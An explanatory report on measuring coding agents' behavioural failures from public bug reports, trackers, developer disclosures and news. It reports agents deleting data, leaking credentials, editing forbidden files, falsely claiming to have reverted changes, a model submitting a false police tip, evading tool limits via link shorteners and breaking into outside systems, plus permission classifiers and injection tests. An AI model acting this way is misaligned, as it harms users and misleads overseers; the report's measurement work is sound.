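# Measuring the behavioural failures of coding agents from public bug reports

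## What counts as a behavioural failure of a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) joined to software that lets it read and edit files, run commands and call outside services to finish a programming task. The developer describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent works on the developer's machine or on a rented server. The main products in late 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Antigravity (Schneider, 2026, *How agents are reshaping software engineering*), GitHub Copilot and Cursor. In *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, 90% of developers used an agent at work at least weekly. Claude Code led with 39%, ahead of Copilot at 21% and Codex at 16%.

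Coding agents occasionally do damage, such as deleting a folder nobody asked them to touch or copying a password into a public file. Users sometimes report this in the product's issue tracker, a public list of problems usually kept on the code-hosting site GitHub. Researchers collect these reports, called issues, to try to measure how agents fail and how badly. The same trackers hold thousands of issues about login errors and flickering screens, so researchers must first decide which issues to count as behavioural failures.

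### From a request to an effect

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing tests", the example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from the request, standing instructions in a project file, notes saved from earlier sessions and some information about the state of the code. The model uses this prompt to choose a first step, which here is to run the tests and see which ones fail.

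The model can only produce text, so it writes a structured request for a command. The software checks whether the command is allowed, runs it if so, and adds the output to the prompt. With the error message now in its prompt, the model requests the relevant source files, proposes an edit, and requests another test run. This cycle repeats, sometimes through dozens of actions, until the model writes a closing message. Claude Code can run any command that the developer could run from the same terminal, including commands that change things on other machines.

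The permission check is the part that has changed most in 2026. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval before most edits, commands and network requests. Since August, new sessions on Anthropic's main subscription plans have started instead in auto mode, which recent versions extend to every plan. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions and blocks those that go beyond the request or reach unfamiliar systems. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

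Codex restricts its agent with a sandbox and an approval policy. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox sets technical limits on which files a command can change and whether it can use the network, while the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing those limits. By default, Codex on a developer's machine can write only inside the active project and has no network access. Users can also send approval requests to a separate reviewer agent instead of answering them themselves.

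Anthropic bases its case for removing the human from the check on how people respond to permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips most checks. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a practice environment, and people guarding their own files might read more closely. Still, the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which looks like fatigue.

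A command's effects are not always reversible. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. It has no such copy of a remote database, and it cannot take back a message sent to an outside service or a new version released to customers.

### Model, harness and tool defect

The software around the model, called the harness, builds the prompts, runs the commands and enforces the permissions. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The model is only part of the explanation when an agent misbehaves, because the harness also affects what the agent does. Raschka argues in *Components of A Coding Agent* that in many applications the surrounding system matters as much as the model. The benchmark *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5, by now an old model, in several harnesses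 on the same kinds of task. On code-writing tasks, GPT-5 left a file with invalid syntax 0.17% of the time in OpenHands and 31.83% of the time in Agno.

A behavioural failure is harm or a breach of instructions that results from what the agent chose to do during ordinary, non-malicious use. "Chose" means only that the agent selected the action when others were open to it. Sorting bug reports requires separating these failures from tool defects, which are ordinary software faults in the product. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a failing test pass. The test fails because a local database holds stale records, so the agent erases the database, which was the only copy, and the test passes. This is a behavioural failure because the harness ran the command as written and the harm came from the choice of command. If the model had instead written a correct two-line fix, but a fault in the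 harness had kept the edit from reaching the disk, that would be a tool defect.

Many reports in the trackers describe tool defects. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) examined 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, an older Google tool. They classed 67% as functional, meaning a core feature did not work, and another 17.9% as usability or display problems. For one user, Codex printed a patch on the screen instead of applying it. Claude Code would not start for a user on Ubuntu because it did not support the installed version of another program.

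Zhang and colleagues see a model's occasional wrong output as instability in the model and not really a bug, and say that users rarely report it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) studies the behaviour that this view sets aside. It excluded setup errors and functional bugs without operational impact, and confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 issues, or about 3%. "Rarely" is therefore fair as a proportion, but the failures include agents deleting weeks of work.

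Some cases are hard to classify. Al Hasan and Biswas include an agent whose internal file-writing tool garbled text by stripping part of the code for each non-English character. If the model asked for the right text and the tool mangled it, that is a tool defect rather than a behavioural failure, however much data it ruined. Long sessions are harder to judge. When a conversation outgrows the space available, Claude Code compresses it into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. If the user said to leave the billing folder alone, and the agent edits it after that instruction is lost, this counts as a behavioural failure because the agent as a whole did what the user had forbidden, even though the model could no longer see the instruction. Whether to blame the model or the harness is a separate question, and bug reports often lack the information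 needed to answer it.

Harm that the user asked for is not a behavioural failure of the agent. If a developer orders the deletion of the wrong table, the mistake is the developer's. To separate such cases, Anthropic scored real sessions both for how severe the harm was and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Clicking "approve" should not count as a request. Users approve 97% of prompts, and most of the paid testers approved a dangerous command, so a click is poor evidence that the user wanted the result.

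### Four kinds of failure

Four categories cover much of what users report. Destructive deletion is removing or overwriting data, code or system files without authorisation. Credential leakage is exposing a password, key or token to a person or place that should not have it. Scope escape is acting on files, systems or tasks outside what the user or the permission settings allowed. A false report of work done is an untrue statement by the agent that it took an action or that the action succeeded. Al Hasan and Biswas call this "deception", but they say the word describes the output, not the model's intent.

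One event can belong to several categories, and the boundaries between them need written rules. In an issue from September 2025, a developer had told Claude Sonnet 4.5 "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code". The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When confronted, the agent falsely said it had reverted the change. This was scope escape followed by a false report, which probably added hours to the developer's work by misdirecting the search for the fault.

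### Ordinary use and attack

Al Hasan and Biswas restrict their study to "unintended harm that arises during benign, goal-directed use". This excludes attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file for the agent to read and follow.

An agent trying to finish its task can cause damage that looks identical to a data thief's. In one session inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and a classifier blocked it. A data thief would have wanted the same action, but no thief was involved, and Claude was looking for another way to deliver the file.

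Failures under attack should be kept separate from failures without an attacker because the two are measured differently. Testers measure resistance to attack by attacking the agent. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's automatic review mode. Those figures depend on how good the attacks were. They don't measure how often either agent wipes a database when nobody is attacking it, which depends on what people ask agents to do and what they let agents access.

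Even careful work can blur the line between security breaches and behavioural failures. To motivate their study, Al Hasan and Biswas cite both a compromised release of Amazon's Q Developer extension and an incident in which an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Only the Replit case is a behavioural failure, because the compromised release was a security breach. The security company Cyera, which sells protection against such losses, applies the distinction strictly in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, its collection of 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker.

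### What field reports add

Researchers usually test coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks run under controlled conditions. Do and colleagues criticise the standard benchmarks for scoring only whether the agent finished the task, so an agent can pass while damaging something else. In their own benchmark, they look for such damage by comparing the project after each task with its original state. The benchmark has about 7,400 tasks built on code from 115 real projects, such as completing a function, deleting a named file or moving a function from one file to another. On the file-management tasks, GPT-5 deleted files that nobody had asked it to delete in 24% of runs in the smolagents harness and 16.5% of runs in the OpenHands harness.

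No collection of user reports can produce a number like that, because users do not report the sessions in which nothing went wrong. But the benchmark's precision depends on artificial tasks. Do and colleagues wrote a template for each type of task and had a language model paraphrase it, and no paying customers depend on the test projects. The benchmark also flags behaviour that few users would complain about, such as opening a file that is not on a set list. And it omits the tasks that go wrong most often in real use. Al Hasan and Biswas found that more than 65% of their incidents arose during bug fixing and during setup or configuration, and the benchmark has no task family for either.

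Field reports come from real machines with real data, and from tasks that no researcher thought to test. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure on Microsoft Azure for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent picked an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, duplicated other services and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400, when about $30 would have been normal. A benchmark would have caught this only if it had a task that included a price list and a reason to check it.

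A report is a public account of an incident, and one incident can produce many reports. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* appear to describe the same incident, so anyone who counts articles would count it twice.

The central difficulty with this method is that an incident can also go unreported, so the absence of a report is weak evidence that nothing happened. The Azure database ran up charges for six months with no report in the tracker, because the developer did not know. Had the agent overspent by five dollars a month instead of several hundred, the developer might well have paid the bill and never filed an issue. Other users notice the damage but restore a backup without telling anyone, or work for companies that would rather not discuss a lost database in public. Users are even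 less likely to discover a failure when the agent wrongly says it has finished the job. When a report does exist, it is evidence that something happened but often weak evidence of why, since users tend to leave out their exact prompts. The number of reports also grows with the number of users, so a count of reports is not a failure rate.

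## Where public reports come from

The largest public source of reports is the issue tracker that a company keeps for its own agent. Reports also appear on user forums, in the news, and in disclosures by the companies that build the agents. Incident databases and security vendors publish collections of cases. An incident such as a deleted folder might appear in all of these sources or none, partly because each has its own rules about what it includes.

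### Issue trackers and their forms

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each kept a public issue tracker on GitHub for their command-line agents: Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Anyone with a free GitHub account can post an issue. Nobody checks it before it appears, and the reporter doesn't have to prove that anything happened. By 14 March 2026 users had filed 32,769 issues about Claude Code and were adding about 2,000 a week, according to *Claude Code's Issue Tracker at Scale* (azkore, 2026). Its author, a GitHub user, discloses at the top that Claude gathered the data and wrote the analysis.

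The companies guide what people report by giving them a form. OpenAI's *CLI Bug* form, for the command-line version of Codex, requires the version number. OpenAI also asks people to install the latest version before reporting a bug, in case the bug has already been fixed. An older OpenAI form, *Bug Report*, directs requests for help to a separate discussion board. Such forms typically also ask for the model, the operating system, steps to reproduce the problem, and any error messages or logs.

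Those fields suit tool defects. If Codex won't start, an engineer may need only the version, the operating system and the error message. Those details explain very little about why Codex erased a folder. The reporter may also be unable to give steps that reproduce the problem, because a model can respond differently to the same request.

Anthropic has offered a separate form for unexpected model behaviour, which is closer to what a researcher would want. It has fields for what the user asked Claude to do, what Claude did instead, which files it touched and whether the user had turned on automatic acceptance of edits. Users still fill these in from memory, often while angry and trying to recover their files.

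Reporters usually leave out the exact prompt, the full command history and the permission settings. Suppose a user reports only "Claude deleted my photos folder". The prompt would show whether the user had asked for more disk space. The command history would show whether the agent deleted that folder by name or deleted something else that contained it. The permission settings would show whether anyone had a chance to stop the command. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the agent ignored an instruction or the harness garbled a file path.

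Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the missing prompts to privacy and to reporters' reluctance to share project details. They therefore recorded the signs of autonomy visible in each issue, such as whether the agent had permission to write files and whether it ran terminal commands, and did not try to infer what the user had meant.

Researchers can sometimes recover the permission settings from outside the bug report. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) notes that some agents keep these settings in a configuration file stored with the project's code. The file may list what the agent can do alone, what needs approval and what it may never do. This helps only if the project is public and the reporter names it. Even then, the user may have overridden the file for the session that went wrong.

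A fuller record often exists in private. Claude Code has a feedback command that sends Anthropic a transcript of the session and then offers to open a draft issue on GitHub. The public issue contains a feedback ID instead of the transcript, and only Anthropic's staff can use that ID to find the session.

### Duplicates, stale issues and automatic closing

People can't carefully read 2,000 issues a week, and Anthropic uses software for most of the sorting. The rules are public because they are in the same GitHub project as the tracker. As azkore describes them in March 2026, one Claude model compared each new issue with existing ones and posted a comment listing possible duplicates. A script closed the issue three days later unless its author had given that comment a thumbs-down. A second Claude model added labels such as "bug" or "invalid" to each new issue and was instructed not to comment.

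Other scripts dealt with inactive issues. After 14 days without activity an issue became "stale", and after another 14 days a script closed it. Issues with at least ten thumbs-up were exempt. Seven days after any closure, another script locked the issue so that nobody could add to it.

By mid-March, 26,792 issues had been closed, about four in five of all those filed. Of the closed issues, 10,069 had the "duplicate" label and 3,147 had the "stale" label, together 49% of closures. Adding the "autoclose" and "invalid" labels raises the share to 71%, though people closed some of the "invalid" issues. Bots therefore probably closed between 49% and 71% of the closed issues. Only 26 closures had labels for missing information or missing reproduction steps, so reports were rarely closed for being vague.

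A closed issue has therefore not necessarily been fixed. At least a dozen issues from early 2026 concern a single family of tool defects, in which Claude Code lost track of saved sessions or the names users had given them. The tracker closed four of these as duplicates and one as stale while users were still running into the problem. Users who found an earlier issue locked had to open a new one, which the software could then close as a duplicate of the locked one. Researchers would miss most of the tracker if they searched only open issues, and would count the same fault many times if they counted every issue about lost session names.

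Removing duplicate reports can make a study undercount behavioural failures. Suppose two developers each lose a project because Claude Code ran the same careless clean-up command. An engineer needs only one issue to investigate, so it makes sense to close the later one as a duplicate, but a researcher counting incidents needs both. Al Hasan and Biswas removed issues that maintainers had tagged as duplicates, along with issues that their own annotators traced to the same incident. Tracing issues to one incident is the right way to avoid double counting. Relying on the maintainers' tag is riskier, because it may mean only that two users had the same kind of trouble, and removing those issues could discard real incidents.

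In its issue form, OpenAI asks reporters to search for existing issues first and, if they find one about the same problem, to add a thumbs-up instead of opening another. This is worse for counting incidents than closing duplicates, because a closed duplicate keeps the second user's account, with a date and version number, whereas a thumbs-up might come from someone who lost a database or someone who merely sympathises.

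Locking also keeps later evidence out of the thread. Under the March rules, if the software flagged an issue as a duplicate and the user did not object, the thread locked after about ten days. A user who worked out two weeks later which command had done the damage could report it only in a new issue.

### Issues written by agents

Agents write some of these reports themselves. A coding agent with access to GitHub's command-line tool can open an issue under its user's account, or the user can ask the agent for a draft and paste it in. The September 2025 issue about the agent that changed a forbidden configuration file may be an example. It refers to the reporter as "User" and includes the words "Claude proceeded to modify configuration files anyway". Claude tends to summarise sessions this way, though people sometimes write about themselves like this too.

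It is hard to tell how many issues contain text written by an agent. Robbes and colleagues list signs of an agent's work on GitHub, including configuration files, the names that agents add to the changes they make, and typical names for branches (separate working copies of the code). Most of these signs are attached to code, so text that a user pastes into an issue form may have none of them.

One advantage of an agent-written bug report is that the agent can copy the commands straight from the session instead of relying on the user's memory. But the agent may be describing its own failure. If it made a false report earlier in the session, as in the configuration-file case, its bug report could confidently repeat the error. Readers can easily over-trust a tidy report with headings and a root-cause analysis.

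### Forums and private support

Some products have no comparable tracker. The company behind Cursor has directed bug reports to a public forum, where they sit among general questions and complaints about pricing. On its report form, it has asked for the version, the operating system, the steps to reproduce the problem and, for trouble with the AI, the model. It has also asked for a "request ID", which lets Cursor's staff look up the exchange in the company's records if the user had privacy mode switched off. As with Claude Code's feedback ID, the most useful evidence stays with the company.

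A forum thread is also harder to count than an issue. Other users add their own stories, so one thread may describe five incidents or contain a long argument about one. Reports sent to a support address or an account manager are not public. A study built on GitHub trackers will therefore find fewer reports about a product like Cursor, regardless of how its agent behaves.

### Disclosures from a developer's own logs

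The companies that build agents can search for failures that no user reported. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of action by Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

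The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Anthropic had it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, which had a form for sending tips to the police. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

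Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account, and the public on 9 October. The discovery came out of a review of model activity that began in July, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story.

The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that, after Anthropic contacted them, the police found Claude's false tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. Someone reading the tip in July would have seen an anonymous message from a supposed witness, with nothing to connect it to Anthropic. The operators of the other websites may have had traces of Claude's requests in their server logs, but they too would have had to guess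 what had caused them.

Users could not have filled the gap either, because no customer was present during these runs to notice a problem and file an issue. Most of the runs were not coding sessions, so few would belong in a count of coding-agent failures. But they do show that an incident can leave a record with an outside organisation and still have no chance of reaching a public tracker.

Searching logs can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns Claude models that broke into real outside systems during security tests, which a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found a fourth incident, from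 January, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and "no other cases of similar or worse severity". The October cases are consistent with this statement because Anthropic rates them as significantly less severe. But a disclosure with a severity threshold leaves out the cases below it, so a reader in September might have concluded that little else had gone wrong.

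The company also decides which other details to publish. In October, Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. As a result, it gave less detail about each case. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but outsiders cannot check this without the transcripts. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it underlined the need for independent verification.

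Other companies may disclose less, or later. In May, during a security test, Google's Gemini gained access to the websites of three real companies by guessing. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached the company. Comparing companies by the number of incidents they have disclosed would penalise those that look hardest for incidents and publish the most.

### News stories and incident databases

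Journalists choose cases that will interest readers. Fortune, Bot Mutiny and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) all put the murder tip in the headline, although it was one example from one of Anthropic's four categories. The link-shortening cases had less chance of coverage because they involved no grieving family or angry police department, and an agent that quietly duplicates a cloud server has even less.

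News stories often include accounts from the people affected, which trackers rarely contain. The police supplied the exact time of the tip, 11:27 p.m., and the fact that nobody had acted on it. A typical story about a coding agent names the product and describes the loss, but seldom gives the software version or the commands. It may also rest entirely on one user's post, and ten articles based on the same post are no better evidence than the post itself.

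General incident databases depend heavily on this coverage. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone, usually as a link to a published article. Human editors decide whether the article describes an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and whether the event already has an entry. Each entry gives the date, the system's alleged developer and deployer, the alleged victims and links to the articles. This keeps incidents separate from reports, as a careful count should. For example, the Replit database deletion appears as one incident.

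The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, relies more on automation. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan news worldwide, pick out articles about harm or potential harm from AI, and group those that seem to cover the same event. It then sorts the events by features such as industry, type of harm and severity. This covers far more news than human editors could, but the grouping can fail when outlets describe an event differently or republish a story in translation.

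Both databases cover everything from self-driving cars to faked videos, so their fields are too general for a study of coding agents. Neither has a standard field for the harness version, the permission settings or the command that caused the damage. They are useful for finding well-known cases and the articles about them. An issue tracker is a better place to find cases like the $2,400 Azure bill that one developer described in a GitHub issue.

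### Compilations by security vendors

Security companies publish collections too, usually as marketing. Cyera advertises its 188 cases as "alarming" and sells a product called Agent Guardian. A longer and more frightening list helps Cyera sell its products, so it has more reason to include doubtful cases than to remove them. That doesn't make the cases false, and a company that specialises in preventing data loss may well find incidents that academics miss.

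The entry rule is also broader than the one for coding agents, because Cyera covers enterprise AI systems in general. A researcher can use the collection as a list of leads, tracing each case back to the user, company or article that first described it and dropping those that involve other kinds of agent. Even then, adding its 188 cases to the 547 failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed would be a mistake without first checking how many events appear in both.

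## Collecting and filtering the reports

Researchers filter a tracker's reports in several steps to find behavioural failures, and every step also discards some reports they wanted. Al Hasan and Biswas were looking for different things than Zhang and colleagues were, and made different choices at almost every step, so neither team's total can be used to check the other's.

### The procedure

A study of this kind can proceed as follows:

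1. Choose the repositories. A repository is a project's home on GitHub, and the issue tracker is part of it. Write down every product considered and the reason for keeping or dropping it.
2. Retrieve all the issues and their comments through GitHub's API, an interface that lets programs request data directly. Save a copy with the date of retrieval.
3. Fix a date window and drop issues filed outside it.
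4. Select issues by label, such as "bug", or by words in the text.
5. Find duplicates and link the reports that describe the same event.
6. Have one or more language models read the remaining issues and discard those that do not belong.
7. Have at least two people read what is left and confirm each case.
8. Throughout, keep a log that gives the issue number, the step and the reason for every exclusion.

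GitHub's API counts pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, as issues. A script can recognise them by their "pull_request" field, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issues*. The API also returns long lists one page at a time. In the example in GitHub's *About pagination*, one request returns only 30 of a repository's more than 1,600 open issues. At that rate, downloading Claude Code's tracker in March 2026 would have taken nearly 1,100 requests. GitHub also limits how many requests a script can make, which is why azkore could only estimate the share of issues that bots had closed.

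The date window matters because the trackers grow quickly. Zhang and colleagues counted 14,804 issues for Claude Code in data ending on 12 December 2025. Three months later there were more than twice as many.

An incomplete final month can also make failures appear to decline. Al Hasan and Biswas report that failures in which the agent loses track of earlier instructions or facts fell every month, from 22 cases in September 2025 to 7 in December and 5 in January 2026. But they accessed the issues they cite on 7 January. If they collected the rest at about the same time, the January count covers only about a week, and the weekly rate was much higher than in December.

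### Which repositories and which issues

The table shows how each study narrowed its pool.

| | Al Hasan and Biswas | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Safety failures in ordinary use | Engineering bugs in the products |
| Repositories | 13 kept out of 19 considered | Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI |
| Issues at the start | 16,586 | 26,675 |
| First filter | Vote of three language models | Closed issues with a "bug" label |
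| Issues left | 789 | 6,051 |
| Second filter | Reading by hand | Reading by hand |
| Issues left | 547 | 3,864 |

Al Hasan and Biswas took their 19 systems from earlier benchmarks and surveys, then dropped six agent frameworks, including OpenHands, SWE-agent and Aider, because tool-level and usage problems dominated those trackers. This is a weak reason, because tool defects dominate Claude Code's tracker too, and the later filters exist to remove them. The six frameworks let a model edit files and run commands, whereas most of the 13 remaining repositories belong to models with no harness of their own. One of the 13 is CodeBERT, an early model that Al Hasan and Biswas describe as limited to understanding code, so it could not have taken a harmful action such as deleting a user's folder.

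Codex and Gemini CLI were not among the 19. Leaving out Codex is a serious gap, because in October 2025 Robbes and colleagues found about 4.4 million traces of it on GitHub, more than for any other agent. The account of the exclusions is also inconsistent. The paper's limitations section says the same filter ran on all 13 repositories, but its appendix says all 19. Without a log of exclusions, a reader can't tell whether the researchers dropped the six frameworks before or after looking for failures in them.

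Zhang and colleagues kept only closed issues, so that each would have enough discussion, a resolution or some confirmation of the defect. This excludes many open issues. In March 2026, Claude Code's tracker had 3,554 open issues labelled as bugs. It also under-represents issues filed in the weeks just before the cut-off, since they had little time to close.

Closure also confirms little when bots close most of the issues. In January 2025, the maintainers of Next.js, a framework for building websites, began automatically closing issues that had been inactive for two years, a limit they later cut to 18 months. They concluded in *How we closed 1500 GitHub issues* (2026) that inactivity was a poor guide to relevance, because an old issue might describe something already fixed or a real bug that nobody had revisited.

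### Selecting by label or by words

Filtering by label is a quick way to cut the pool, but projects use labels differently. Requiring a closed issue with a "bug" label kept 49% of Codex's issues and only 8% of Gemini CLI's. This is probably because Gemini CLI's maintainers applied the label less often or left more of the labelled issues open, not because bugs were six times as common among the Codex issues. Zhang and colleagues knew that labelling varied and used the label only as a first pass.

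*It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (Herzig, Just and Zeller, 2013) measured how often such labels are wrong, using 7,401 reports that five open-source Java projects had marked as fixed. One author read every report and assigned it a type using written rules. A second author then re-read the 3,093 that seemed to have the wrong type, without seeing the first author's choice. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else, such as requests for new features or corrections to documentation. Across all types, 42.6% of reports were mislabelled. Both figures are lower bounds, because nobody re-read the reports whose labels the first author had accepted as correct.

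The opposite mistake was rare, as only 2.8% of the feature requests and 2.3% of the improvement requests turned out to be bugs. For tool defects, this suggests that a search for the "bug" label misses little and that people can remove the noise by reading the results.

Herzig and colleagues counted a report as a bug only if the remedy was a correction to the program's source code. A maintainer who uses this definition could reasonably leave the bug label off a report of a behavioural failure. When an agent deletes a folder, for example, the harness may have worked as designed, and the remedy may be a new model or a clearer warning. The 2013 sample from Herzig and colleagues contained only fixed reports, so it can't show what happens to issues that maintainers ignore or never label.

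The labels a tracker offers also matter. Two of the five Java projects used Bugzilla, which offered few types besides "bug" and "feature request". In those projects, 57% and 60% of the reports filed as feature requests were something else. In the three projects that used Jira, which had more types, the figure was between 0% and 9%. Anthropic's separate form for unexpected model behaviour raises a similar problem. One of the failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed has the tag "MODEL" in its title where many others have "BUG", which suggests the user chose that form. If nobody later added a "bug" label, a search by label would miss the report.

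Searching the text for words such as "deleted" avoids relying on labels, but users describe their losses in unpredictable ways. In one confirmed case, Claude Code removed part of a user's code after the user had selected "no". In the title, the user complained that Claude had acted as if they had said yes, but didn't mention a deletion. The title of another confirmed case is just the words "bug" and "security". A search therefore has to cover the full text and use a long list of words, but it will then return thousands of issues in which a user only asks how to delete a session.

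### Screening with language models

Al Hasan and Biswas used three language models, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and DeepSeek-R1, to judge the issues. The same models had earlier screened research papers for the study by majority vote. All three are old by late 2026. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but researchers would still need to measure its error rate.

The three models selected 789 issues, and human readers confirmed 547 of them as real failures. The precision, or the share of selected issues that were real failures, was therefore 69%. The recall, or the share of all real failures that the models selected, is unknown because it depends on how many real failures are among the 15,797 issues the models discarded. The paper's methods section does not describe any check of those issues.

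Al Hasan and Biswas say that their filter favours precision over recall and may under-represent weakly documented incidents. It probably excludes short, angry reports from users about problems such as a missing folder more often than tidy reports drafted by an agent.

A screen's precision in one pool is also a poor guide to its precision in another. The models passed 462 research papers in a first batch, and the researchers kept 148 (32%). In a second batch, found by following citations, the models passed 2,329 and the researchers kept 37 (less than 2%). Some of this drop was to be expected because the models judged only whether a paper was mainly about code generation, while the researchers judged whether it described a failure.

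A fifth of the final 185 papers came from the second batch, after the main search had missed them. Researchers could check the recall of an issue screen in the same way, by starting from the confirmed cases, following their links to other issues, and counting how many real failures the screen had rejected.

### Estimating the missed cases

Reading a random sample of the discarded issues gives a more direct estimate. Suppose researchers draw 300 of the 15,797 at random, read them by the same rules as the rest, and find no behavioural failures.

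Finding no real failures in a random sample of 300 discarded issues doesn't prove that the other discards contain none, but it puts a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the share of discards that are real failures. If that share were p, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n for a random sample of n cases with no hits.

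In this example, the screen could have missed up to 1% of 15,797, or about 158 real reports, compared with the 547 that the study found. Its recall would be at least 547 out of 705, or about 78%.

Finding one real failure among 300 would give a best estimate of about 53 missed reports and raise the upper bound to about 250.

Herzig and colleagues needed an average of four minutes per report, so reading a sample of 300 issues would take about 20 hours, while reading every discarded issue would take more than 1,000. Lowering the upper bound to 50 missed reports would require a sample of about 950 issues with no missed reports in it, which would take 63 hours to read. Researchers could also use their time better by sampling more heavily from the issues on which the models disagreed, because an issue that one of three models marked to keep is more likely to be a real failure than one that all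 three rejected. They would then have to estimate the number of missed reports in each group separately and add the estimates together.

The estimate covers only reports that the models discarded. It misses failures described in the OpenHands or Codex trackers if nobody collected those issues, and failures that users never reported.

### Duplicates

Several reports may describe one event. On the AI Incident Database's *LLM-integrated code assistants* page, the single entry for the Replit deletion has five reports attached. In an issue tracker, the extra report often comes from the same person. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, the user Saw_Moe described how an agent had erased a folder of source code. A reply said that internal teams would investigate and recommended filing bug reports directly through Google's Antigravity. If the user followed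 that advice, one event now has two reports in two places. The post also shows how a search by product can go wrong, since its title attributes the deletion to Claude, but the harness was Google's.

To link reports of the same incident, researchers can compare the reporter's username, the date, the software version, the file paths and the commands. Two reports that both mention a 35-megabyte dataset and a $2,400 bill almost certainly describe the same event, but two that both include "Claude deleted my project" may share only the kind of failure. Researchers can use a language model to find likely pairs, but a person should decide whether they match, because a false match removes a real incident from the count.

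One report may also describe several events. In *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reports losing a project and the other contents of its parent folder on two occasions. The user didn't know whether Cursor, Claude Code or the operating system was to blame. The post describes two incidents if an agent was responsible and none if macOS was.

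The user who filed the September 2025 issue about the forbidden configuration file also described a separate failure, in which the agent added a software package without checking that it would work on the company's servers. The production system crashed, and the user had to roll it back in an emergency. Al Hasan and Biswas allowed an issue to have several category labels, so they could record both problems, but the issue still counts once among the 547. Their total is therefore the number of reports, although they call them incidents.

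Some reports describe a recurring failure. One user wrote in the title of a Claude Code issue that the agent "frequently violates" instructions in the project's guidance file, but "frequently" can't be converted into a number.

The cleanest solution is to keep two lists, one of reports and one of events, with links between them. The Replit deletion would have one line in the list of events and five in the list of reports. A report of recurring behaviour would have one line in the list of reports and a note that the number of events is unknown. Researchers can then publish both totals, and readers who disagree with a link can undo it.

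Neither study gives enough detail for that. Zhang and colleagues removed 2,187 issues by hand under four rules, one of which covered duplicates, but they report only the totals before and after. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of these were repeat reports of the same event and how many came from separate users with the same problem.

### Reading by hand

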